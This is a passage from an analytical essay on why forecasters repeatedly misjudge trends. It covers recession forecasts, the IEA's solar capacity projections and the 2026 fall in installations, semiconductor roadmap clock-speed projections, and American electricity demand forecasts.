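The forecasters remained too pessimistic for another year. In December 2023 they expected growth of 1.3 per cent for 2024, about half the actual rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024). But Gascon (2025), in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, judged the forecasts for 2025 rather accurate.

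Ryan Boyle, an economist at the bank Northern Trust, blamed the mistaken recession forecasts on several standard warning signs, in an article that Fortune (2024) summarised. The first official figures showed output falling in two successive quarters in early 2022, which is a common textbook definition of a recession. Employment and spending looked healthier, and statisticians later revised one of the falls into a rise. The yield curve had also inverted, with long-term interest rates below short-term ones. An economist who had followed Rudebusch and Williams's advice to watch the spread between these rates would have been more worried about a recession, and their forecast would have been less accurate.

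Methods that try only to detect a recession once it has started have had mixed results with this period. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* presents an algorithm that detected all six recessions in its test period but also classified the 2023–24 labour-market slowdown as one. A version trained on data that include the slowdown no longer makes this mistake, but that is to be expected because the slowdown was in its training data. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) presents a method based on output instead. Trained on data ending in 2021, it gave essentially no chance of a recession from 2022 to 2025. Because there was no recession in those years, this result tests only whether the method raises false alarms, not whether it misses recessions. Still, the economists' mistake is easier to understand given that some labour-market data led even a method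 designed to detect recessions to classify the slowdown as one.

### Slow updating

An and colleagues tested for slow updating by comparing two successive revisions of the same forecast:

revision from April to October = c + β · (revision from the previous October to April)

The slope β was 0.35 for private forecasts and 0.21 for the IMF's. So when private forecasters cut a forecast by 1 point, they could expect to cut it by about another third of a point later. This is good evidence of slow updating because it comes from all 1,306 country-years, without selecting any by outcome. It also agrees with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's result for American inflation forecasts.

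In recession years, however, the private forecasters' slope falls to about 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An and colleagues conclude that there is no such sluggishness in recessions, and cite work by Coibion and Gorodnichenko that found less of it in American recessions too. The estimate is too imprecise to support so strong a conclusion. The test also starts with the revision after October of the year before, when forecasters had already missed 139 of the 153 recessions, so it cannot show whether they were slow during the months that mattered most.

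Economists seem to revise their growth forecasts often, but by too little. In recession years the consensus changes every month, and individuals also update often. Ahir and Loungani therefore reject, for growth forecasts, the explanation in one of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's models, that many forecasters leave their forecasts alone for months at a time. Forecasters may instead revise too little because their data are noisy, or because, as the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 1987, we "break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

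### The crowd and the cost of a false alarm

Forecasters may also stay close to the consensus so that, if they are wrong, they are not wrong alone. Loungani and Trehan cite a study by Gallo, Granger and Jeon, who found in three countries that the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasts. The consensus could then settle on a value far from the eventual outcome. Copying can still be sensible, because other people's forecasts contain information. It also doesn't favour forecasts of growth, since forecasters can converge on predicting a recession too, which may be part of what happened in 2022.

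A forecaster could instead gain attention by making a forecast that differs sharply from the others. An and colleagues' data cannot show whether this happens, because the data are averages, and a few extreme forecasts have little effect on an average.

Commercial pressure to be optimistic does not seem to be the main reason private forecasters miss recessions, because forecasters at public institutions do no better. Private forecasters might still face such pressure. The forecaster Gary Shilling told a magazine that "most economists are paid to be cheerleaders". The comparison between public and private forecasters is imperfect, because the IMF may also have reasons to avoid alarming people, and each group can read the other's forecasts.

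In April of the year before, forecasters missed 148 recessions and raised 8 false alarms. This imbalance doesn't show that false alarms hurt forecasters more than misses, because forecasters with no fear of false alarms would also miss most rare events, for the base-rate reasons discussed earlier. Forecasters who feared false alarms would predict a recession only when they were nearly certain, so most of their predictions should be correct. Only 5 of 13 were correct in April, and 14 of 32 in October. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that forecasters were holding back until they were sure.

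Forecasts of booms provide another check, because a fear of wrongly predicting recessions should not stop anyone from predicting strong growth. An and colleagues counted 175 booms, which they defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasts for these years also started near normal, and they were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters lack information rather than incentives. The support is weaker than it looks because they again selected the years by outcome, but the results do show that forecasters miss booms as well as recessions.

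### Unpredictable causes

Some recessions follow events that no economist could be expected to foresee. Forecasts of American growth in 1991 stayed above 2 per cent until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Loungani and Trehan think output might not have fallen in 2001 without the attacks of 11 September.

If such shocks were the whole explanation, forecasters should do better when there is no sudden crisis. An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis and found almost the same pattern in the rest. However, the remaining recessions may have had other sudden causes.

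Economists also have trouble recognising a recession that has already begun. In late August 1990, a month into the American recession, the Federal Reserve's chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that anyone who thought it had started was almost certainly wrong. He had excellent access to data and was speaking to colleagues, so a lack of data and fear for his public reputation are not very convincing explanations. Early figures for a downturn can look much like those for a brief slowdown, as they did again in 2022, when the slowdown proved brief.

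## Solar power: a levelling-off forecast year after year

The International Energy Agency (IEA) covers solar power in its *World Energy Outlook*, which contains scenarios that run for decades, and in its *Renewables* reports, which forecast about five years of new capacity. Both repeatedly projected that yearly additions would stay close to their latest level, but additions kept growing. In 2026 they seem to have fallen for the first time in years.

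### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the chart that made the IEA's record of forecasting solar power famous. One line shows the capacity the world added each year, in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Each of the other lines shows the yearly additions projected in the main scenario of one edition of the agency's Outlook. The line for actual additions climbs more and more steeply, while each projection starts near the latest figure and then runs roughly level.

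Drawing such a chart from projected totals requires converting them into yearly additions. If an outlook has total capacity rising from 500 GW to 1,500 GW over ten years, the average addition is 100 GW a year. This is a net figure, because panels that replace worn-out ones don't raise the total, so it should be compared with actual net additions. Net and gross additions have differed little so far, since most of the world's panels are only a few years old.

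The main scenario in the 2018 edition was slightly below a no-change forecast, with yearly additions declining steadily from around 100 GW to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Yet even in the edition's lowest scenario, solar overtook every other source of power except gas in installed capacity by 2040. Capacity can grow this much without a rise in yearly additions, because adding about 100 GW a year for two decades adds about 2,000 GW in total.

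The table compares six IEA projections with later figures. The three for 2022–26 cover all renewable power and are five-year totals divided by five. The 2025 Outlook's figure comes from only one of its scenarios.

| Report | Yearly additions around publication | Projected yearly additions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook 2018* | about 100 GW of solar | 90 GW in 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
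| *Renewables 2020* | almost 200 GW of renewables | 218 GW, 2022–26 | at least 500 GW, 2022–25 |
| *Renewables 2021* | about 290 GW of renewables | 299 GW, 2022–26 | at least 500 GW, 2022–25 |
| *Renewables 2022* | about 290 GW of renewables (2021) | 384 GW, 2022–26 | at least 500 GW, 2022–25 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2025* | about 600 GW of solar (2024) | about 540 GW up to 2035 | 547 GW expected in 2026 |
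| *Renewables 2026* | 634 GW of solar (2025) | 632 GW in 2030 | not yet known |

### Koomey's check

Koomey tested whether the flat line made sense alongside what we know about the cost of solar panels. Each time the world's cumulative production of panels has doubled, their cost has fallen by 20 to 25 per cent. This regularity, known as *Wright's law*, holds for many mass-produced goods. If the world has 500 GW of panels, roughly the total at the end of 2018, and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years, cumulative production rises fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings. The cost then falls by 40 to 49 per cent:

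1 − 0.80^2.32 ≈ 0.40

1 − 0.75^2.32 ≈ 0.49

The agency's flat forecast implies that panels will become much cheaper but buyers will install no more of them each year than before. That could happen if something else limited installations, but a modeller would need to identify that limit.

Koomey also had a colleague plot yearly installations in three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 editions. In the Current Policies Scenario, government support ends when existing laws expire. In the New Policies Scenario, the one on Hoekstra's chart, governments renew it. The Sustainable Development Scenario adds stronger measures. Renewing support almost doubled yearly installations by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. The stronger measures roughly doubled installations again in both editions. Koomey concluded that policy was the main driver of solar growth in these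 scenarios, and perhaps the only one.

His other suspicion, that the IEA's model capped solar power, is based on his work on a study of how the US government's National Energy Modeling System treated wind power. As he remembers it, the team found three layers of arbitrary limits, which held wind back even when they added a high carbon tax. This makes a similar cap in the IEA's model plausible, but it is not direct evidence of one.

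### The defence that scenarios are not forecasts

According to this defence, a scenario hasn't failed if governments do more than the agency assumed. The agency still publishes such scenarios. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) explains that the Current Policies Scenario in the *World Energy Outlook 2026* includes only measures that governments had implemented by August 2026.

Koomey's comparison can be used to test this defence, because the Sustainable Development Scenario assumed much stronger policies. If the main scenario had yearly installations of around 100 GW and the stronger policies doubled them, the Sustainable Development Scenario reached roughly 200 GW a year by 2040. The world installed three times as much in 2025. The main scenario assumed policies that were too weak, but even much stronger policies would have left the projection far too low. The rest of the error must come from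 other assumptions, such as how fast costs would fall, how strongly buyers would respond, or how much solar a grid could take.

The errors also went in the same direction for many years. If governments regularly strengthen their support for solar power, a scenario with fixed policy is a poor guide to what will happen, even if every calculation in it is correct. The agency never promised that such a scenario would predict the future, but readers still needed a forecast, and the *Renewables* reports were supposed to provide one.

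### Did the five-year forecasts do better?

The five-year forecasts were also too low. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, compared three successive IEA forecasts of how much renewable capacity the world would add from 2022 to 2026. The IEA forecast 1,092 GW in its 2020 report, then raised this to 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022, an increase of 76 per cent in two years.

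The IEA attributed the 2022 revision to the energy crisis and to policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody could have put those policies into a forecast in 2020. But the IEA had already raised the forecast by 404 GW in 2021, before the invasion, so the crisis can explain at most about half of the 76 per cent.

Even the highest of the three forecasts was too low. According to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), the agency expects almost 4,800 GW of additions in 2026–31, almost 60 per cent more than in the previous six years, so the world must have added about 3,000 GW in 2020–25. Since additions were rising, at least two thirds of that, or about 2,000 GW, came in 2022–25. The world therefore passed the 2022 forecast a year early. The 547 GW of solar that the IEA expects for 2026 would take the five-year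 total for 2022–26 beyond 2,500 GW, more than twice the 2020 forecast.

In the 2020 and 2021 forecasts, yearly additions also stayed close to their level at the time. The average forecast for 2022–26 was only 9 per cent above 2020 additions in the 2020 report, and 3 per cent above 2021 additions in the 2021 report. The scenario defence only partly covers these reports. They were forecasts, not policy scenarios, but the agency's forecasters still had to decide how much new policy to expect.

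Either anchoring on the latest figure or counting only policies already in place would produce this pattern, and we can't tell from the forecasts which explanation is right. The forecasts are evidence against simple statistical caution, because forecasters should have become less cautious after so many years of forecasting too low.

### The fall in 2026

In 2025 the IEA began to lower its forecasts. *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025) cut expected growth in renewable capacity for 2025–30 by 5 per cent. It cut expected growth by almost half for the United States, where the government was ending tax credits early and restricting permits. The agency also expected yearly additions to dip between 2026 and 2028.

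The dip in annual solar installations seems to have begun. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects the world to install 547 GW of solar power in 2026, 14 per cent less than the 634 GW of 2025. BloombergNEF (BNEF), an energy research company, expects 556 GW, down from 655 GW in 2025.

These are estimates for an unfinished year, and the consultancy Intertek CEA disagrees with them. Its third-quarter report forecast roughly 650 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026* (2026). That would be a rise from the IEA's figure of 634 GW for 2025, but a fall from the 664 GW that Kizhakedath (2026) gives in *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. It would also be a fall from the count of about 690 GW by the IEA's own photovoltaic research programme, which pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026) reports.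 The gap between the highest and lowest counts is more than half the expected fall, so it's only safe to compare years within one organisation's series.

BNEF's successive forecasts for 2026 show how the expected fall grew. The global figure for early 2025 comes from pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and most of the others from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

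| Date of forecast | World in 2026 | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 753 GW | | |
| December 2025 | 649 GW | 341 GW | 308 GW |
| October 2026 | 584 GW | 271 GW | 313 GW |
| November 2026 | 556 GW | 243 GW | 313 GW |
| *Installed in 2025* | *655 GW* | *383 GW* | *272 GW* |

In early 2025, BNEF did not foresee the downturn. By December it expected a small decline, to 6 GW below the eventual total for 2025, and it now expects a fall of 99 GW. Economists similarly lower their forecasts in steps that are each too small as a recession approaches. In an interview quoted in Energy Security Freedom's *Renewables Only Make Reliable Coal, Gas, and Nuclear More Costly* (2026), BNEF's solar analyst Jenny Chase said "We were too bullish" and that this was the first time the company had got it significantly wrong on the high side.

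China accounts for the whole decline. In June 2025 it replaced fixed payments for new solar and wind farms with competitive auctions, which left developers exposed to market prices. Those prices were already falling around midday. All the panels in a region produce most of their electricity at the same time, so each new one lowers the price during the hours when it produces the most. Grids also can't always carry the surplus. In the first half of 2026, China turned away enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026).

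Part of the fall in Chinese installations is probably due to timing. Official figures in DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026) show 71.8 GW of additions in the first half of 2026, against 212.2 GW a year earlier. For the first nine months, pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026) gives 110.8 GW, against 240.3 GW. By subtraction, additions from July to September rose almost 40 per cent, from 28 GW in 2025 to 39 GW in 2026. Developers had apparently rushed to finish projects before the rules changed in June 2025, so additions were unusually high in the first half of that year and unusually low in the months after.

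Even so, 39 GW a quarter is well below the pace of 2025 as a whole. By the end of October, the official total for 2026 was only about 124 GW, roughly half of what BNEF expects for the year. Some of this gap probably comes from different ways of measuring capacity, and Chinese developers usually finish many projects in December. But BNEF may still cut its forecast again.

### Has solar power reached a turning point?

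Yearly additions have very probably peaked, at least for now. Total capacity is still growing, but at a slower percentage rate. By the research programme's count, the world's solar capacity grew by about 30 per cent in 2025, to 2,960 GW. Additions of around 550 GW in 2026 would reduce that growth rate to a little under 20 per cent. In China, capacity was still 16.3 per cent higher at the end of October than a year before, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

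It's less clear whether the peak will last. BNEF blames saturation in the largest markets, which should get worse as people install more panels unless storage and grids catch up. pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) reports that the analytics firm GlobalData instead blames policy changes in a few large countries and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals. The two explanations overlap, because China changed its policy partly in response to the midday surplus of solar power. BNEF expects additions outside China to rise by 15 per cent in 2026, so there is no sign of a worldwide limit yet.

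Both the IEA and BNEF expect additions to start growing again in 2027, but slowly. The IEA forecasts 632 GW for 2030 and BNEF 658 GW, each within 3 GW of its own figure for 2025. The IEA is again forecasting almost no net growth, although its earlier flat forecasts proved wrong. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the agency's total for 2026–31 as 3.6 TW, or 600 GW a year.

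I would not dismiss it for that reason, though.

Midday prices and wasted electricity now provide evidence of saturation that earlier editions lacked. BNEF at first expected more growth than occurred, then arrived at nearly the same forecast.

A peak at around 650 GW doesn't make forecasts of a peak at around 100 GW right. If additions in 2035 were no higher than the 632 GW that the IEA forecasts for 2030, the 2018 Outlook would still be too low by a factor of seven. Earlier editions also forecast a levelling-off that didn't happen, and those forecasts still count as errors. The fall in China does weaken two of Koomey's criticisms. Policy turned out to matter a great deal, since the largest market shrank by more than a third after the rules changed. Limits on how much solar a grid can absorb also turned out to be real, although they took effect when annual additions were several times those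 in the 2018 scenario.

Trend extrapolation has now failed too. Annual deployment grew from about 100 GW in 2018 to 655 GW in 2025, an average of 31 per cent a year. Extending that trend gives about 858 GW for 2026, which is 54 per cent above BNEF's latest forecast. Even repeating 2025's growth of 15 per cent would give 753 GW, also above the forecast. In May 2026, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* mocked the agency's solar projections and stated that deployment grows at the same rate every year. Growth had already slowed by then, and BNEF had been forecasting a small decline for 2026 since December 2025.

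### Experts and simple rules on energy costs

Cost forecasts allow a fairer comparison of experts with simple rules, because researchers can apply the same rule to several technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues did this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). They compared actual costs in 2019 with experts' forecasts from past surveys and with model forecasts generated from the data available at earlier dates. Some of the model forecasts used Wright's law, and the others assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year.

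The simple rules did better overall, but both the rules and the experts underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, so the experts' caution can't be the whole explanation. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect. The six technologies are also not independent tests, because they are all in one sector and the same policies can speed up several of them at once.

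Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 earlier projections of how the cost of solar power would change between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the kind of large models that inform climate policy. On average, the projected cost fell by 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection showed a fall of more than 6 per cent a year. The actual cost fell by 15 per cent a year.

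| Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 23% |
| 6% (upper limit of the projections) | 46% |
| 15% (actual) | 80% |

Measured on the logarithm of cost, the average projection has an adjustment ratio of only 0.16. All 2,905 projections cover the same decade of the same technology, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,905 independent forecasts would be. Solar power is also well known for surprising forecasters, whereas forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture have tended to be too high. Still, solar costs had been falling for decades before 2010, so the modellers had evidence against the sharp slowdown they projected.

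Way and colleagues' method combines Wright's law with a random error, much as Farmer and Lafond did for cost trends over time. It requires an assumption about how much people will build, and their fast-transition scenario assumes that solar and other clean technologies keep growing at their recent rates for about another decade. The fall in yearly additions in 2026 counts against that assumption. It affects the cost forecasts less, because cumulative production keeps rising even when yearly additions fall. At about 550 GW a year, the world would double its 2.96 terawatts of solar in a little over five years, and costs would fall by a further 20 to 25 per cent if Wright's law still held.

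The United Nations has made a similar error in forecasting birth rates. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes countries where the birth rate kept falling steadily while successive UN projections had the decline slowing almost at once. As with solar power, the forecasters updated the starting point but still expected the trend to bend soon. They had reason to expect the decline to slow eventually, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but that limit gives very little indication of when. South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile continue. The post selects countries with persistent declines, so it shows that the error occurs outside technology but not how common it is among UN projections.

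## Processor speed and electricity demand: growth that bent while forecasts went on

Solar forecasters kept wrongly expecting growth to stop, while chipmakers and American electric utilities kept forecasting fast growth for years after it had slowed.

### Why clock speeds rose and then stalled

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its *clock speed* is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The chip industry included its expectations for clock speed in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which covered about the next 15 years and came out in a full new edition every two years.

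Until 2000, the roadmap assumed that top clock speeds would double with each generation of chips. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) attributes half of this growth to smaller transistors, which switched about 1.4 times as fast in each generation. The other half came from dividing the work into shorter steps, which let the clock run another 1.4 times as fast.

Engineers knew they could not keep shortening the steps, because storing each step's result takes some time however little work the step does. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, measured steps in delays of a simple standard circuit and put the practical minimum at about 14 to 16 delays. Processor steps had recently shrunk from 32 delays to about 25 in one generation, so there was room for only about two more such cuts.

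The gains from smaller transistors depended on *Dennard scaling*, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A transistor's power use when switching is roughly proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every length 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by a factor of 1.4, V² falls by a factor of 2, and f can rise by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip is faster and produces no more heat.

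The rule broke down because the voltage could not keep falling. The current a transistor leaks when it is off rises exponentially as its switching voltage falls. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Designers had been using up their margin even earlier. ITRS reports that voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 of its old value per generation, instead of the ideal 0.7, while clock speed doubled. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat changed by a factor of

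2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 2

So heat per unit of area was already doubling with each generation. The cost of packaging and cooling stopped the increase when processors reached about 120 watts. After that, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processing units (*cores*) on one chip instead of making one unit run faster. Intel reached 3.8 GHz with its Pentium 4 in November 2004, a month after cancelling a planned 4 GHz version.

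### What the roadmap projected

The table compares processor speeds in GHz from three editions of the roadmap with those of Intel's fastest desktop chips. The 1999 figures come from a 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the 2001 figures from Kahng, and the 2007 figures from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007).

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Intel's fastest desktop chip |
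|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.8 | 1.7 | | about 2 |
| 2005 | 3.5 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 4.7 | under 4 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 5.9 | under 4 |
| 2014 | 13.5 | | 7.9 | a little over 4 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 9.2 | a little over 4 |

Some of IBM's server chips ran faster, at 4.7 GHz in 2007 and 5.5 GHz in 2012, but their speeds levelled off too. For desktop chips, the 2001 edition's figure for 2016 was too high by a factor of six or seven. The IEA's 2018 solar scenario was too low by about the same factor.

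The 1999 edition's projection of clock speed for 2005 was nearly right. The 2001 edition raised that projection by almost half, even though Kahng, who chaired its design group, announced "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node" (a *node* is a generation of chips). The group foresaw that growth would slow and gave a good reason for it, but it expected speeds to double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that, whereas clock speeds almost stopped growing.

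The increase may have been a response to recent success. Design & Reuse (2001), a trade publication, reported that chipmakers were reaching 2.1 GHz that year, ahead of the 1.8 GHz in the roadmap's 1999 edition. The roadmap also included a more cautious scenario, in which clock speeds rose only because transistors got smaller. This scenario put speeds at 3.4 GHz in 2005, but still had them doubling every six years after that and reaching 9.6 GHz in 2014.

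A mistaken assumption about voltage explains much of the error. The 2001 roadmap projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.7 volts by 2007 and 0.5 volts by 2013. The 2007 edition gave 1.1 and 0.9 volts for the same years. Since power rises with the square of the voltage, a chip at 1.1 volts produces about two and a half times as much heat as the same chip at 0.7 volts and the same clock speed. This extra heat made the projected speeds much harder to reach than the 2001 edition implied.

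### How long the projections took to come down

According to the roadmap's 2007 edition, the 2005 edition projected that clock speeds would grow by about 17 per cent a year through 2022, the same rate it assumed for transistor speed. The 2007 edition cut this to 8 per cent, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep chips below 200 watts. The 2011 roadmap still allowed for clock speeds to rise by up to 25 per cent per generation, which is about 8 per cent a year if a generation lasts three years.

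The first full edition after the stall kept the old growth rate and the next halved it, but seven years after the stall the projections still did not match actual speeds. The 2007 edition projected 14.3 GHz for 2022, when the fastest desktop chips reached just under 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

There was evidence of a problem before the 2005 edition came out. In April 2005 the blog post *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) called higher clock rates a "dying corollary" of Moore's law and recommended using many processors at once. In July, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), the roadmap official Bob Doering described the proposed new edition as "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several key measures of scaling, though these may not have included clock speed. He also spoke of growing difficulties. Naffziger (2006) told engineers that frequencies had levelled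 off and named power limits as a cause.

This makes the 2005 projection a reasonable example of assumption drag, though a mild one, because the stall had lasted only about a year. The 2007 edition is harder to excuse because it still projected that clock speeds would triple in 15 years, even though the power limit was already known.

The roadmap's defenders can argue, as the IEA's do, that its numbers were not forecasts. Kahng described the document as setting requirements for suppliers and listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" as one of its tensions. The industry called targets with no known solution "red bricks". Such a target can be useful even if the industry misses it, because suppliers need to know what to work on. But ITRS (2001) also described the American roadmaps that preceded it as a 15-year outlook on the industry's major trends, which sounds much more like a forecast.

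The 2007 revision gives this defence some support. It lowered the projected growth of clock speed but kept the 17 per cent target for transistors. In the 2005 edition, the clock speed had followed the transistor target, so perhaps nobody forecast it separately. That would explain the error better than anchoring on a recent clock speed does.

Like the roadmap, the book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems* was optimistic. It was written when the fastest processors ran at slightly above 3 GHz, and it forecast 10 GHz within five years.

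### The same industry's false alarms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The roadmap repeatedly forecast that this growth would slow, but it did not.

The industry mainly measured progress by the *half-pitch*, half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip. Reducing it by 30% halves a transistor's area. Kahng shows that the 1994 roadmap expected this reduction every three years, but the industry achieved it every two. An early American roadmap, which *International Technology Roadmaps* reproduces, put the smallest features at 0.18 microns in 2001 and 0.10 in 2007. The industry reached 0.13 microns in 2001, and the 2007 edition put the half-pitch of memory chips at 0.065 microns. If the two measures are comparable, about 2.4 times as many transistors fitted in a given area in 2007 as the early roadmap implied.

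The forecasters responded much as the IEA did with solar power. By 1999 they had noticed the faster pace, so they brought one generation forward by a year but assumed the three-year cycle would then resume. In the 2000 update they brought the next generation forward by a year and considered three scenarios for what would follow, all of which returned to a three-year cycle. The 2001 edition forecast the same return for memory chips, and Kahng's summary adds "but….so we have said before".

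The 2001 edition correctly projected a half-pitch of 65 nanometres (0.065 microns) for 2007, the same figure as in the 2007 edition, although earlier warnings had been false alarms.

Other forecasts concerned the end of Moore's law itself. Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* in 1999 that the industry had no known solutions to several basic obstacles to making transistors smaller. Robert Colwell, then at the US military's research agency DARPA, said in 2013 that the law could end as early as 2020, or perhaps 2022. The last full edition of the roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021 and that manufacturers would stack them vertically instead.

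Packan's obstacles were real, but engineers got round them with new materials and transistor shapes. The later forecasts are harder to score. Manufacturers were still introducing denser chips in 2025, so progress had not stopped. But some recent generations have increased density by much less than a factor of two, so anyone who defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years can reasonably say it has ended.

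The same organisation therefore missed a bend in clock speed and raised false alarms about density. General optimism or pessimism can't explain both errors. The forecasters treated the recent fast pace of density growth as temporary and expected a return to the older, slower cycle. They expected the transistor's steady improvement to carry over to clock speed. The physics of each limit was fairly well known, but they misjudged which limits engineers would get round, and at what cost.

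### American electricity demand after 1973

From 1960 to 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, doubling roughly every ten years. Utilities needed long forecasts because a large power station could take a decade to build. Each year, the North American Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), combined their forecasts into a projection for the next ten years. NERC still publishes ten-year projections.

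In 1974 the utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7.5 per cent a year, but over the following decade it grew by 2 to 3 per cent. Over ten years, growth at 7.5 per cent a year raises demand by 106 per cent, while growth at 2.5 per cent raises it by 28 per cent, so the forecast level was about 60 per cent too high.

Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, noted that the projected growth rate of electricity demand fell every year. On a chart, each new forecast starts from the latest demand and rises a little less steeply than the one before, so the lines spread out like a fan. The utilities were slowly learning from their errors, whereas the IEA's solar scenarios kept much the same flat shape from one edition to the next.

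After the 1974 forecast, each of the next nine, through 1983, was lower than the one before. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of nine cuts in a row would have been 1 in 512. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence that forecasters updated too slowly, because a sound forecaster can expect many small revisions in one direction and a few large ones in the other. Still, a utility planner in 1980 could have noticed the pattern and cut the forecast further.

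A forecaster who always projected the average growth of the past ten years would produce a similar fan of forecasts. Suppose growth drops at once from 7 to 2.5 per cent. Each year, a year of slow growth replaces a year of fast growth in the average, so the forecast falls by 0.45 percentage points a year and takes a decade to reach the new rate. The utilities' forecasts fell by roughly half a point a year, to about 3 per cent by the early 1980s. This doesn't prove that the utilities used such an average, but it shows that forecasters can revise slowly without being attached to an old forecast.

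It was also hard to tell at first whether the slowdown would last, because the years after 1973 included a recession and forecasters could have expected electricity demand to recover with the economy. Nelson and colleagues therefore compared the utilities' projections with those of simple statistical models, to see whether forecasters using standard methods should have done better. This is a fairer test than asking why nobody foresaw the oil embargo.

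*Retrospective forecasting* is another way to find the cause of such an error, by working out what a forecaster would have predicted with better information. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* used it on the forecasts from 1974 to 1983. It suggests that the utilities did not expect the economy to slow, and that they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them. Either mistake about prices would have produced the same forecast, although the first is a wrong input to a good model and the second is a flaw in the model itself.

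Incentives may also have contributed. Utilities risk blackouts if they build too little, and they can often recover the cost of excess capacity from their customers. This encourages high forecasts, but it doesn't explain why they came down so steadily.

### The flat years and the upturn

Growth in electricity demand slowed again after 2007, and demand barely rose for more than a decade. At first the financial crisis seemed to be the cause. Electricity Forum's *NERC forecasts summer demand to drop in North America* reported that NERC expected summer electricity use to fall to about its 2006 level. A few years later, NERC's forecast for total peak demand was 3,700 megawatts below its forecast for 2011, according to Electricity Forum's *NERC reports on summer peak demands*. This was another small cut, less than 1 per cent of the total.

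Electricity demand began growing faster in the 2020s, largely because of data centres, many of them for AI. In December 2023 NERC forecast that summer peak demand would rise by about 80 gigawatts over ten years. It raised its ten-year forecast to 132 gigawatts in its next assessment and to 224 in December 2025. Electricity use has grown more modestly so far, by roughly 2 per cent in 2025. In January 2026 the US Energy Information Administration forecast growth of about 1 per cent for 2026 and 3 per cent for 2027.

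These upward revisions could also be too large. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same data centre, so the utilities may be counting some projects more than once. Many planned data centres also depend on how long the AI investment boom lasts.

Some people had predicted a rise in demand, but most got the timing or the cause wrong. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computers and the internet could be using half of America's electricity within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey, among their main critics, estimated that data centres used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity in 2010. Huber and Mills were right that computing would eventually strain the grid, but a utility that had built for their forecast would have had surplus capacity for decades. In 2018 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory published scenarios in which electric cars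 and heating raised demand substantially. Demand did rise, but data centres have so far contributed more than cars and heating. Utilities raised their own forecasts only once developers were asking for connections.

### Why broad audits give such different scores

Clock speed and electricity demand are only two cases, and people remember them partly because the forecasts failed. Audits that cover many technology forecasts avoid some of this selection bias, but the share of forecasts rated correct ranges from 14 to 76 per cent across audits.

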